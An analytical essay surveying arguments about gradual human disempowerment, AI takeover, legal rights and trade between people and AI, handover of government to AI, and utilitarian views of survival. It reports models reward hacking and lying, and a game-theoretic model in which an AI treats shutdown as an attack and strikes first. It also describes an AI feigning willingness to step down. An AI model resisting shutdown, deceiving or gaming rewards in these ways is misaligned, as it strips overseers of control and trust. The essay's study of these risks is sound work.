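People might seem to have little to fear if every AI system were loyal to its user, an objection that *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* develops at length. People would no longer earn wages, but some would own the machines and receive the profits. These owners wouldn't have to supervise their AI to stay competitive. They could tell it to make as much money as possible, leave it alone for years and still decide how to spend the proceeds. This is a good answer to Mowshowitz's seventh claim, because competition may force people to give up running their businesses without forcing them to give up owning them.

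The post then questions whether the argument applies to the most powerful people, the few dozen who control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI were loyal and truthful, it would warn them before they lost power. They would also be few enough to make a deal, with AI to help them negotiate. The post therefore considers it more likely that a small group of humans will gain extreme power. Its guess is that everyone losing power, even though alignment has been solved, is a tenth as likely as either such a concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

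The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a related objection. Cowen expects AI systems to check and balance one another, since American and Chinese systems are unlikely to join forces against people. He adds that any individual today would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but societies very rarely do this. Mowshowitz replies that the argument never required AI systems to collude. He says rivalry among humans doesn't protect monkeys, which survive because many people want them to. He also expects many people to release AI systems that have no owner and acquire property of their own.

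Duvenaud doubts that ordinary people would have powerful, loyal AI. A government would be very unlikely to let its citizens own systems that could organise a coup, so it would keep the best ones for itself. That is a serious worry for most of humanity, but the critic's main point still holds, because the people running the government would still be in charge and would presumably want at least themselves and their families to survive.

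The argument is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned, meaning that it doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve its users' interests either. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that this condition probably wouldn't last, because people would put millions of very fast AI researchers to work on alignment. Either those systems would help solve it, or they would be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

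Even so, the post describes a version that its author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about twenty companies build frontier AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Customers could get good advice, but most choose systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. They also come to believe that it is fine for AI to spend resources on projects of its own. A sensible minority keeps using truthful AI, but its share of wealth shrinks and everyone else takes its warnings as an attack on their status.

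### Noticing in time

People have more time to react to a slow process than to a sudden takeover. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until the problems appear, when people will understand them better and have stronger AI to help. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. History suggests people would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers wrecked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

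These examples show that people resist, but are weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had more leverage because the studios still needed scripts from them, and a strike is useless once the employer no longer needs the labour. People who hope to protect themselves by withholding their work would have to do so before AI can replace them.

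Kulveit and colleagues worry that even if people noticed what was happening, they would have to respond through the same governments, markets and media that were already becoming less responsive to them. They propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic. He asks what good human overseers would do if they knew that the AI made better decisions and that anyone who slowed things down would probably be replaced.

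Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong protections for workers, China's government keeps tight control over AI, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Some societies might keep their people in charge while others did not, and if even one such society survived, humanity would not go extinct.

Whether a society that protects its people could survive depends on how those protections affect its economy. If they slow its growth by one percentage point every year, its economy halves relative to its rivals' about every 70 years, and it may eventually be unable to defend itself. If they cause a single large economic loss, it falls behind once and then stays in roughly the same position relative to its rivals. Much of the dispute about competition is over which of these is more realistic, and neither side has measured this.

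Researchers have barely begun to measure gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud said in 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on an index of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a narrower problem, whether people come away from real conversations with AI with distorted beliefs or with value judgements that aren't authentically their own. It distinguishes this from the structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people have fewer and fewer ways to influence society. Everyone could use AI wisely and still have no influence over the economy, so a good result in such studies wouldn't rule out the structural loss.

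### Institutions that outlive their purpose

Even if democracy arose because states needed their citizens, it might survive after that need ends. Jedlička discusses how early choices can become very hard to reverse. Parliament settled Britain's dispute over railway gauges in 1846, and once companies have laid thousands of miles of track, changing the width is expensive even if a better one exists. Voting rights and welfare systems could last for similar reasons, because courts, officials and habits have developed around them.

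Duvenaud replies that institutions can survive while losing their power. Kings once owned everything and commanded absolute obedience, but their successors became figureheads. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy had land and political connections and could see what the new entrepreneurs were doing. Yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as far as Duvenaud understands, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

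The history of aristocrats and figurehead monarchs is good evidence that formal ownership doesn't guarantee lasting influence, but poor evidence that anything worse would follow, because aristocrats didn't starve and figurehead monarchs live in palaces. If humanity ended up in a similar position, people would lose control of the future but keep a pleasant life. Duvenaud would answer that kings and aristocrats lived among other humans, whereas people would be competing for sympathy with beings that might be more charismatic and seem more deserving.

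### What Duvenaud means by doom

Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He uses the word to mean that almost everything he values has been destroyed and that whatever forces direct civilisation won't produce anything valuable. People might not literally be dead. He gives the example of a world that has forced them to be uploaded to computers as poor copies that nobody ever runs.

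Duvenaud's estimate isn't specific to gradual disempowerment, although Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual routes. In the future he considers most likely, people lose some of their power gradually and then lose the rest through an alignment failure or a faster takeover.

His estimate also depends heavily on what he counts as good. He expects competition to replace humans with something better at growing and probably alien to human morality. When Wiblin asked for his estimate if he counted a lively future full of such beings as valuable, he lowered it to 5–10%, mainly for the risk that a single stable power would take over and lock in the wrong values. At least 60 percentage points of his original figure therefore come from his judgement that a world of successful competitors would be bad, especially if his family and most of humanity had died to make way for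 it. He gave no separate figure for extinction.

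## The view that people could live well without being in charge

The aristocrats in Duvenaud's example lost their influence but kept their estates. Some writers think humanity could do at least as well after losing its dominant position, though they disagree about what would protect it. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, describes a common but mostly unspoken expectation that market competition will push people aside. He allows that people might benefit greatly if the machines that replaced them held them in high regard. People might also be protected by law, by the kinship a new majority of digital people felt with them, or by terms humans had set when they chose to hand over control.

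### AI that cares about people

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. At a conference in Las Vegas, he said that a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The baby gets its way because its mother finds its crying hard to bear and wants it to do well, even though it can't force her to do anything. Hinton thought people should aim for the baby's position, though he admitted he didn't know how to achieve this technically.

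Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that people would live freely and well only if AI cared directly about their welfare. Hinton wants this care to be a strong motive in AI rather than one small preference among many.

The standard picture of success is the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels Iain M. Banks began publishing in 1987. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and habitats. Nobody has to work, and people spend long, healthy lives on games, travel, art and love affairs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Elon Musk calls the novels the best picture of an AI future and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good one. According to a survey Parekh cites, Musk feared in 2015 that people would end up as AI's pet Labrador, but had accepted the prospect by 2026.

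Banks's Minds like people, and they also watch one another's behavior. In *Excession* (1996), other Minds shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. A novel isn't evidence about real AI, but this one includes a safeguard that the comparison with a mother leaves out. Some mothers are neglectful or cruel, and their babies depend on other adults to step in. People who relied on AI for protection would likewise need the caring systems to be strong enough to restrain any that didn't care.

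In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that technology has matured, AI is safe and politics has gone well, and asks what would be left for people to do. Besides losing their jobs, people would lose the practical reasons for many other activities. Going to the gym would serve no purpose if a pill gave the same fitness, and parents might find that a robot looked after their child better than they did. Bostrom thinks a good life could still contain pleasure, absorbing activities, goals that people set themselves as they do in games, and traditions that count only if a person carries them out. This helps explain how people could live well under caring AI, but because he assumes the dangers have been avoided, it gives no reason to think that future is more likely.

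Developers may instil care badly or not at all. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. His evidence concerns present methods, so it doesn't rule out better ones. But it means kind behaviour may be a poor guide to whether an AI cares, because a model that aims for high scores has a reason to appear caring.

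AI systems' care for people would also have to survive as they designed their successors. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing it on. The chance that it lasts 100 generations is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per generation, the chance is about 90%. Hinton replies that most caring AIs wouldn't want to remove their own maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. They might also be much better than human engineers at checking what their successors valued, which would bring the chance closer to 100%.

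This is a good reply if the original care was sound. If training instead produced the distorted version Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which resembles concern for people only in familiar situations, a loyal AI would carefully preserve that distortion. Hinton's proposal therefore depends most on the first systems that people can no longer correct.

### Law that the strong also need

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people should worry less about AI's values and more about the laws that govern it. Most people live safely among strangers who care little about them. In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued that shared laws could also keep peace between people and machines, even if their values differed.

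Retired people illustrate his argument. They own a good deal and produce little, yet younger and stronger people don't kill them for their savings. Affection is part of the reason, but allowing such killings would also make everyone else's property less safe. If AI systems relied on the same courts and property rights as humans to settle disputes among themselves, robbing humanity could damage institutions the AI systems needed. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar argument for offering AI systems legal personhood and ownership of the computing resources they run on. It argues that they would have reason to keep to such a contract because it would protect them from one another as well as from people.

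For this to work, there must be many AI systems, none strong enough to do without law, that share a legal system with people. It must also be hard to take away people's rights without making everyone else's less secure. That last condition is doubtful, because AI systems could clearly distinguish themselves from humans and agree that only humans had lost their protection.

An example from Portuguese history supports both sides. Portugal's inquisitors targeted the richest Jewish merchants to extort their wealth. Once the Inquisition imprisoned a Portuguese trader, his foreign creditors couldn't recover their money, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese trader. Robbing a minority harmed the wider economy, as Hanson's argument implies it would, but the robbery continued because the Inquisition profited and the king and nobles could do little to stop the Church.

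### Trade as an alternative to war

The Portuguese case comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), which makes the most detailed argument that law could keep the peace between people and AI. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, assume that AI is at least partly misaligned, can reason strategically and is moderately powerful, meaning that people can't reliably control it and it can't be sure of defeating them. They treat humanity as one player and AI as another.

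Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. Its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and the police and courts will back the owner. The AI therefore has reason to disable people before they can stop it from pursuing its goals, and people have reason to disable the AI before it tries. Salib and Goldstein count any such move as an attack, including a shutdown or retraining by humans. They give the choices illustrative payoffs, with the human payoff first in each cell:

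| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI leaves them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

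A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be switched off would be enough. People would get little in return for granting it, so an AI would expect them to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient. If people thought AI was getting stronger, they would also be tempted to attack while they still could.

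Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides would be better off. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. That is tiny compared with 5,000, but an attack ends the game, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, and the choice looks like this:

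| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **People trade** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

The game must have no known end. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would do better to attack just before it. Expecting that, each would attack one exchange earlier, and by the same reasoning they would end up attacking at the start.

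### What the model leaves open

Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. Their own numbers don't support that. If the AI attacks, people get nothing by trading and 1,000 by attacking, so war is still a stable outcome. Rights add a second stable outcome, peace, but it depends on each side believing that the other will choose it.

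How much trust this takes depends on how much the trade is worth. Let *V* be what each side expects to earn from lasting trade, and *p* the probability that the other side attacks at the start. Trading is better than attacking if

(1 − *p*)*V* > 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be below (*V* − 5,000)/(*V* − 4,000). At *V* = 10,000, trade is worth the risk unless the chance of an attack is above about 83%. At *V* = 5,001, a chance of one in a thousand is already enough to make attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can help here by giving both sides a peaceful arrangement to expect of each other. That is plausible if trade is very valuable, but no legal signal is likely to be clear enough if trade is barely better than war.

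Trade is worth more than attacking a peaceful partner only if the players are very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 gained by attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. A player who thought there was more than a 0.06% chance of trade ending before the next exchange would therefore gain more by attacking, however long the game might last. With one exchange a day, that is about a 20% chance of trade ending within a year.

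A more basic problem is that the game ends after an attack, while an AI that had defeated humanity would keep building and growing. The 5,000 therefore has to include everything it could ever do with the world. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) states the same condition more generally. In its model, conflict is the only equilibrium if confrontation is worth at least as much to the AI as peace. Trade prevents war only if people add more to what the AI could achieve alone than it would gain by taking their resources.

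Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on people remaining worth trading with even after AI is better than they are at every task. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone less skilled can be worthwhile if it frees one's own time or equipment for a more valuable use. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers, but steering the repair robots would use computing power that could otherwise find primes. It hires people to do the repairs and gives them in exchange something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula.

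Whether this works depends on what the AI is short of. It will hire a person only if doing so uses less of its scarcest resource than doing the job itself. People don't need advanced computer chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips may hire them for a very long time. But people do need energy, so an AI that is short of energy would be competing with them for it. Humanity uses 20 terawatts, or about 2,500 watts per person, and even a resting body uses roughly 100. Once a robot could do the work with less energy than it takes to support a worker, the AI would save energy by dismissing the worker. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

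Other writers also disagree about how long people's usefulness might protect them. Live Science introduces an extract from a book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock by claiming that AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful. But in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Stock (2026) finds it plausible that within 200 years people might seem like ants to a superintelligence.

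Salib and Goldstein support their model with research on human conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These results make it more credible that trade can reduce hostility, but they come from groups of humans who could hurt each other and whose labour remained valuable. They are weak evidence of how a partner would behave once it no longer needed the other side.

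### Laws without a human enforcer

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) raises the objection to legal protection that people can no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpasses human abilities. Salib and Goldstein largely agree. They don't claim that rights would restrain an AI that could reliably overpower humanity and needed nothing from it. To avoid creating such an AI too quickly, they would deny AI any right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its workings private.

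Hanson's argument is the natural reply, because AI systems could go on enforcing a law that people were too weak to enforce. The two arguments apply to different stages. Trade could keep the peace while people still had something to offer, and afterwards the AI systems' need for order among themselves could protect people's property. People would then depend on income from what they owned. The riskiest time would be between these stages, when people were no longer useful and AI systems hadn't yet established institutions that they were afraid to damage.

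Some critics fear that AI rights would make people less safe from the start by outlawing an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts regularly balance rights against each other, and that the law could let people switch off a dangerous AI after a fair procedure. This seems legally sound, but in Salib and Goldstein's model a shutdown is an attack. An AI would therefore still have a reason to strike first unless it trusted human courts to distinguish a dangerous system from an unpopular or unprofitable one.

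### Becoming a minority among digital people

In Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, the beings who take over from present-day humans are recognisably human. Karnofsky thought their world could be free of disease and material poverty, but that it could also be horrifying if the wrong people controlled the computers, because whoever designs a virtual world can decide what its inhabitants are able to do.

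Biological humans could quickly become a minority. If a million digital people doubled in number every year, they would reach eight billion in about 13 years. Biological humans might then live like the residents of an old village that a city has grown around, with little say over the city but on reasonable terms with their neighbours.

This route has an advantage over Hinton's, because nobody has to design concern for people into an unfamiliar kind of mind. The earliest digital people might have parents and childhood friends who were still biological. But no one yet knows how to create a digital person, and digital people would have to exist before misaligned AI took over, or at least be able to resist it.

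Digital minds' sympathy for humans might also fade. A digital society running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand years of history in one calendar year. Its members might soon feel about as close to biological humans as people today feel to the subjects of a medieval king.

Competition could speed this up even if no individual changed their mind. Suppose 99% of digital people cared about biological humans and 1% didn't, and that the uncaring 1% grew by 10% more in each round of copying because they spent nothing on protecting anyone else. They would be the majority after 49 rounds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson explores a world with similar pressures and expects most of its digital workers to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. The majority would then be human in origin but very unrepresentative of humanity.

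The best reply is that a digital society could also be far more stable than any human one. Its founders needn't age or die, and they could build limits on copying and protections for biological humans into the computers it ran on. This stability is part of why Karnofsky thought this century might lock in a civilisation's values. But the same methods could keep a cruel regime in place just as well, so the safety of biological humans would depend on getting the rules right early, while humans still had enough influence to insist on them.

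### Handing over control on purpose

All the routes described so far could happen without anyone choosing them. In late 2026 a debate began over whether people should give up control deliberately. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls someone at a leading AI company telling her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier, so the figure is an impression rather than a survey result.

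Scott Alexander defends this view, which he calls "handoverism", in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He rejects successionism, the view that AI should replace people even at the expense of their interests. A handoverist instead puts human interests first and thinks that AI in positions of control may serve them best. Alexander compares government to a service such as rubbish collection, which people are happy to automate if machines do it better.

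Alexander describes five versions, each stronger than the one before. In the first, "Kemalist AI", politicians stay in office, but the AI systems that make up the army are loyal to democracy rather than to any commander. Like Duvenaud, he worries that AI could free would-be dictators from their need for workers and soldiers. If AI soldiers obeyed the president, the president could stage a coup. If they obeyed several officials jointly, those officials could divide power among themselves. He can imagine requiring a majority of voters to approve every military order, but thinks it very unlikely that anyone would do this.

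The name presumably refers to Turkey's army, which long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. If so, the comparison is also a warning, because that army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and any guardian of democracy can misjudge when democracy is in danger.

"President Claude" describes an AI that would govern as well as guard the constitution. Alexander imagines an amendment that allows an AI to stand for president, so voters would still choose who governs them. Alexander then asks whether readers would vote for an AI that was wiser than its human rivals, unable to lie and closest to their own political views.

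In the "Parliament of Angels", each person has an AI representative that learns their political views, perhaps from essays or a questionnaire. These representatives spend thousands of hours negotiating with one another and vote as their owners would with more information and time. Anyone can overrule their representative and vote directly. People therefore keep more control than they would under a single ruler like President Claude, even though AI does more of the political work.

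Alexander calls his fourth version the "Night Watchman", the usual name in political philosophy for a state that does little more than enforce contracts and protect people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI that kept to that role would prevent wars and murders but leave people to organise the rest of their lives. In the final version, "God", people would ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it saw fit, once they were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

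The versions require different kinds of trust. People would have to trust a night watchman to judge when to use force, but a godlike ruler to judge everything. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough, and where most of humanity would give its consent. President Claude and the Parliament of Angels at least involve voting. The last version depends on people being satisfied but doesn't specify how many or which ones. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of a handover.

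The most serious practical objection is that people may be unable to take control back. They could set a time limit, keep a veto or hold elections, but if AI ran the army, these checks would work only as long as the AI chose to honour them.

Alexander's case for Kemalist AI suggests the reply that keeping humans in charge may be irreversible too. Defenders of freedom would have to stop every attempt by a leader with an AI army to seize power, because a single success could be permanent. If that is right, people can't avoid the risk of permanent rule by refusing to hand control to AI, and an AI loyal to democracy might be less dangerous than a human with the same army.

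That comparison is much more favourable to the modest versions than to a godlike ruler. If an AI army protected elections, people could still change their laws and leaders, and so correct many mistakes. People could also start by appointing AI officials for fixed terms, while human forces could still remove them, and see whether the officials stepped down. But even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the officials didn't want power, because an AI that did want it would have good reason to step down for as long as people could force it to.

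## What total utilitarianism says about survival without control

Even if the hopeful writers are right and people live well on Earth while AI controls everything else, total utilitarianism could still count that future as an almost complete loss. On this view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare across all beings who ever live, where welfare means how well a life goes for whoever is living it. Human control and human survival matter only through their effect on that total, and it makes no difference which species benefits. People on Earth would be such a small part of a civilisation spread across the stars that their welfare would affect the total far less than how the stars are used.

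### Counting the lives that could exist

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people the resources within reach could support. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about ten trillion (10^13) stars. Advanced machinery around one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer. The machinery around each star could therefore run 10^25 humanlike minds at once, for a total of 10^38 across the supercluster. If each life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10^38 fewer lives.

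Bostrom's more cautious estimate leaves out digital people and allows ten billion biological humans per star, or 10^23 in total. Even then, each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives. He stressed that the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that making sure people eventually reach the stars matters more than getting there quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause lasts years or decades, so a small change in the chance of ever reaching the stars outweighs a large change in the date. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His definition of existential risk includes futures where people survive but never get to use the stars. According to an Effective Altruism Forum entry also called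 *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

Bostrom points out that people who value things besides pleasure, such as friendship, noble character or beauty, will reach the same conclusion if they think a good life matters no less when it comes later or when many other people are also living well. The argument also assumes that the future lives will be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption, since people commonly think most lives today are worth living.

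In his philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) makes the argument in terms of time. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting another billion years, roughly as long as the Earth stays habitable. If it does, he allows at least a 1% chance that it settles other stars and survives for 100 trillion years, until the longest-lived stars burn out. Together these give at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving 100 trillion years, which adds at least 10 billion years to humanity's expected future. He admits that any specific probability here is arbitrary, but claims that going below 1% at either step would take more certainty about the future than anyone has.

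Beckstead uses "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any valuable successors. He also thinks Bostrom's maxim of minimising existential risk is too narrow, and recommends looking for any change that puts civilisation on a better long-term course. Making a surviving civilisation 1% better for trillions of years would be worth a great deal.

Beckstead quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second destroys everything civilisation might have become. An AI takeover differs from nuclear war because an AI that killed everyone would still be there and might go on to fill the galaxy. It might also spare everyone but still take away everything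 they could have become. Total utilitarians therefore need to know what the AI would do with the rest of the universe as well as how many people would survive.

### A worked example

Take Bostrom's cautious figures, with 10^13 stars that can each support 10^10 people. Suppose AI takes over and leaves humanity only the Sun. Ten billion people live there in comfort, which is 10^-13 of the possible total. Let *v* be the value the AI creates with all the other stars, as a share of the most that anyone could create with them. If its machines feel nothing and make nothing of value, *v* is 0. If they have good lives, *v* is positive, and if they suffer, it is negative. The total value of the future, as a share of the maximum, is then approximately

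*W* = *h* + *v*,

where *h* is 10^-13 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't.

| | *v* = 0 | *v* = 0.01 | *v* = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| **Comfortable survival** | 0.0000000000001 | 0.0100000000001 | −0.0099999999999 |

Survival is better than extinction in every column, but always by the same ten-trillionth. The differences between columns are far larger. Extinction with *v* = 0.01 contains as much welfare as 10^21 people living well, while comfortable survival with *v* = 0 contains only as much as ten billion people. Under total utilitarianism, the first outcome is therefore 100 billion times better, even though every human dies in it.

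A total utilitarian who maximises expected welfare would even give up comfortable survival with *v* certain to be 0 for a lottery in which everyone dies but *v* has a better than one in 100 billion chance of being 0.01.

The result hardly depends on the number of stars. If AI could reach only the roughly 10^11 stars of the Milky Way, extinction with *v* = 0.01 would still have about a billion times the value of comfortable survival with *v* = 0. If the other stars could run digital people while the Sun supported only biological ones, humanity's share would drop from 10^-13 to 10^-28.

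The example also shows that, by the totalist measure, a pleasant life on Earth can be an existential catastrophe, and a slightly larger one than extinction. Comfortable survival with *v* = 0 loses 99.99999999999% of civilisation's potential even though nobody dies, while extinction with *v* = 0.01 loses 99%.

Survival still matters in practice, because the table treats *h* and *v* as independent and they probably aren't. An AI that spared people because it cared about conscious beings might also create some happy ones elsewhere. If learning that people would survive raised one's estimate of *v* by only one part in a billion, that would be worth 10,000 times as much as the survivors' own lives. Survivors might also regain control one day. To a total utilitarian, any chance of that above one in ten trillion would be worth more than everything else about their survival. In both cases, survival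 matters mainly for what it implies about the future beyond Earth. If the loss of control is permanent and *v* is 0, survival adds only the ten-trillionth that comes from the survivors' own lives.

### What Soares and Greenblatt take from this

Some people who work on AI risk weigh survival and control in much this way. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said he wasn't highly confident that humanity would get no future at all, since it might get a small one on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo. He hadn't thought much about which was most likely, because "it doesn't much matter relative to the issue of securing the cosmic endowment", meaning all the matter and energy a civilisation could reach. He said his main focus was making the future of the physical universe wonderful.

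Soares may not be a total utilitarian, and he also cares about beings other than humans. He and Yudkowsky write in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they have "broad cosmopolitan values" and don't expect AI to fulfil them. In terms of the example, they would welcome a high *v* even if the beings who enjoyed it weren't human, but they expect *v* to be low.

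Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI safety at Redwood Research, says in the organization's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that whether a takeover by misaligned AI has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing literal extinction probably shouldn't change people's actions much, at least under what he calls typical worldviews. He reasons that even if people survived, they would be disempowered, and the future would probably be much less good because of what happened to the cosmic endowment.

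Greenblatt's conclusion may hold for many people who don't care about distant galaxies. Suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of takeover by one percentage point. If 10% of takeovers end in extinction, the measure prevents about 8 million deaths in expectation, out of a population of 8 billion. If 90% do, it prevents about 72 million. Someone who cares only about those deaths has nine times as much reason to adopt the measure in the second case, but preventing even 8 million deaths would justify considerable expense.

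The odds of extinction matter more when safety measures compete. One team might work on preventing takeover, while another tries to make AI more likely to spare people if prevention fails. The second team's work could be very valuable to someone who mainly wants people to live, if most takeovers would otherwise be lethal. A total utilitarian would see almost no value in it unless it also raised *v*.

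Christiano's comments in the same discussion fit Greenblatt's view. Christiano considers the probability of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, so the exact figure has little effect on how much he cares about AI risk. He says he also cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, not only about whether people literally die.

### The reply that people care more about being killed

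A commenter objected to Soares that most people care much more about whether they, their loved ones and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. The commenter also worried that, if survival is fairly likely, telling people they will almost certainly die would be dishonest and could frighten them into supporting a cause that mainly serves someone else's concern for the cosmic endowment. The commenter said that people warning about AI should meet the same standard as climate activists, who shouldn't falsely claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

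Soares rejected the charge. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means that it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely and expected humanity to die in the ordinary sense. He also doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. Many say so when asked, but he guessed that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken.

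Much depends on that guess, and Soares gave no evidence for it in the thread. People make sacrifices for grandchildren they will never meet and forests they will never visit, which suggests their concern reaches beyond their own lives, but it doesn't follow that they would care about 10^23 strangers in proportion to their number. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge on their book's website that people commonly just don't want their families and friends to be killed.

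If a campaign against building superintelligence relies on the threat of death, good evidence that AI would let people live would remove most of the public's reason to support the campaign, but not a total utilitarian's. The public and total utilitarians can work together as long as both expect extinction, and they might discover how different their goals are only if that expectation changes.

### The same outcomes on other views

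Other theories of value differ sharply on the comparison that is easy under total utilitarianism. The table below gives each theory's assessment of comfortable survival with *v* = 0 and extinction with *v* = 0.01.

| View | Comfortable survival, *v* = 0 | Extinction, *v* = 0.01 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total utilitarianism** | 10^10 lives' worth of welfare | 10^21 lives' worth | Extinction |
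| **Person-affecting view** | People alive today live on | People alive today all die | Survival |
| **Average utilitarianism** | Everyone has a good life | Depends how well each AI mind's life goes | Either |
| **Bounded value** (half the maximum at 10^9 lives) | 91% of the maximum | Almost 100% of the maximum | Extinction, narrowly |
| **3% yearly discount** (AI's civilisation 1,000 years away) | 10^10 lives' worth | About 10^8 lives' worth | Survival |

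*Person-affecting views* say that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The happy machines that make *v* positive would exist only if the AI created them, so on these views their absence is no loss. Negative *v* is harder for these views to handle, because many people who see no reason to create happy beings still think it wrong to create miserable ones. On a version that includes this asymmetry, a future in which AI spread suffering across the universe would be terrible whether or not humanity survived.

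In 2003, Bostrom assessed extinction from a person-affecting view. If nobody alive would ever benefit from settling space, each person would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. He called this a disaster on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease, making it a very important concern but not one that outweighs all others.

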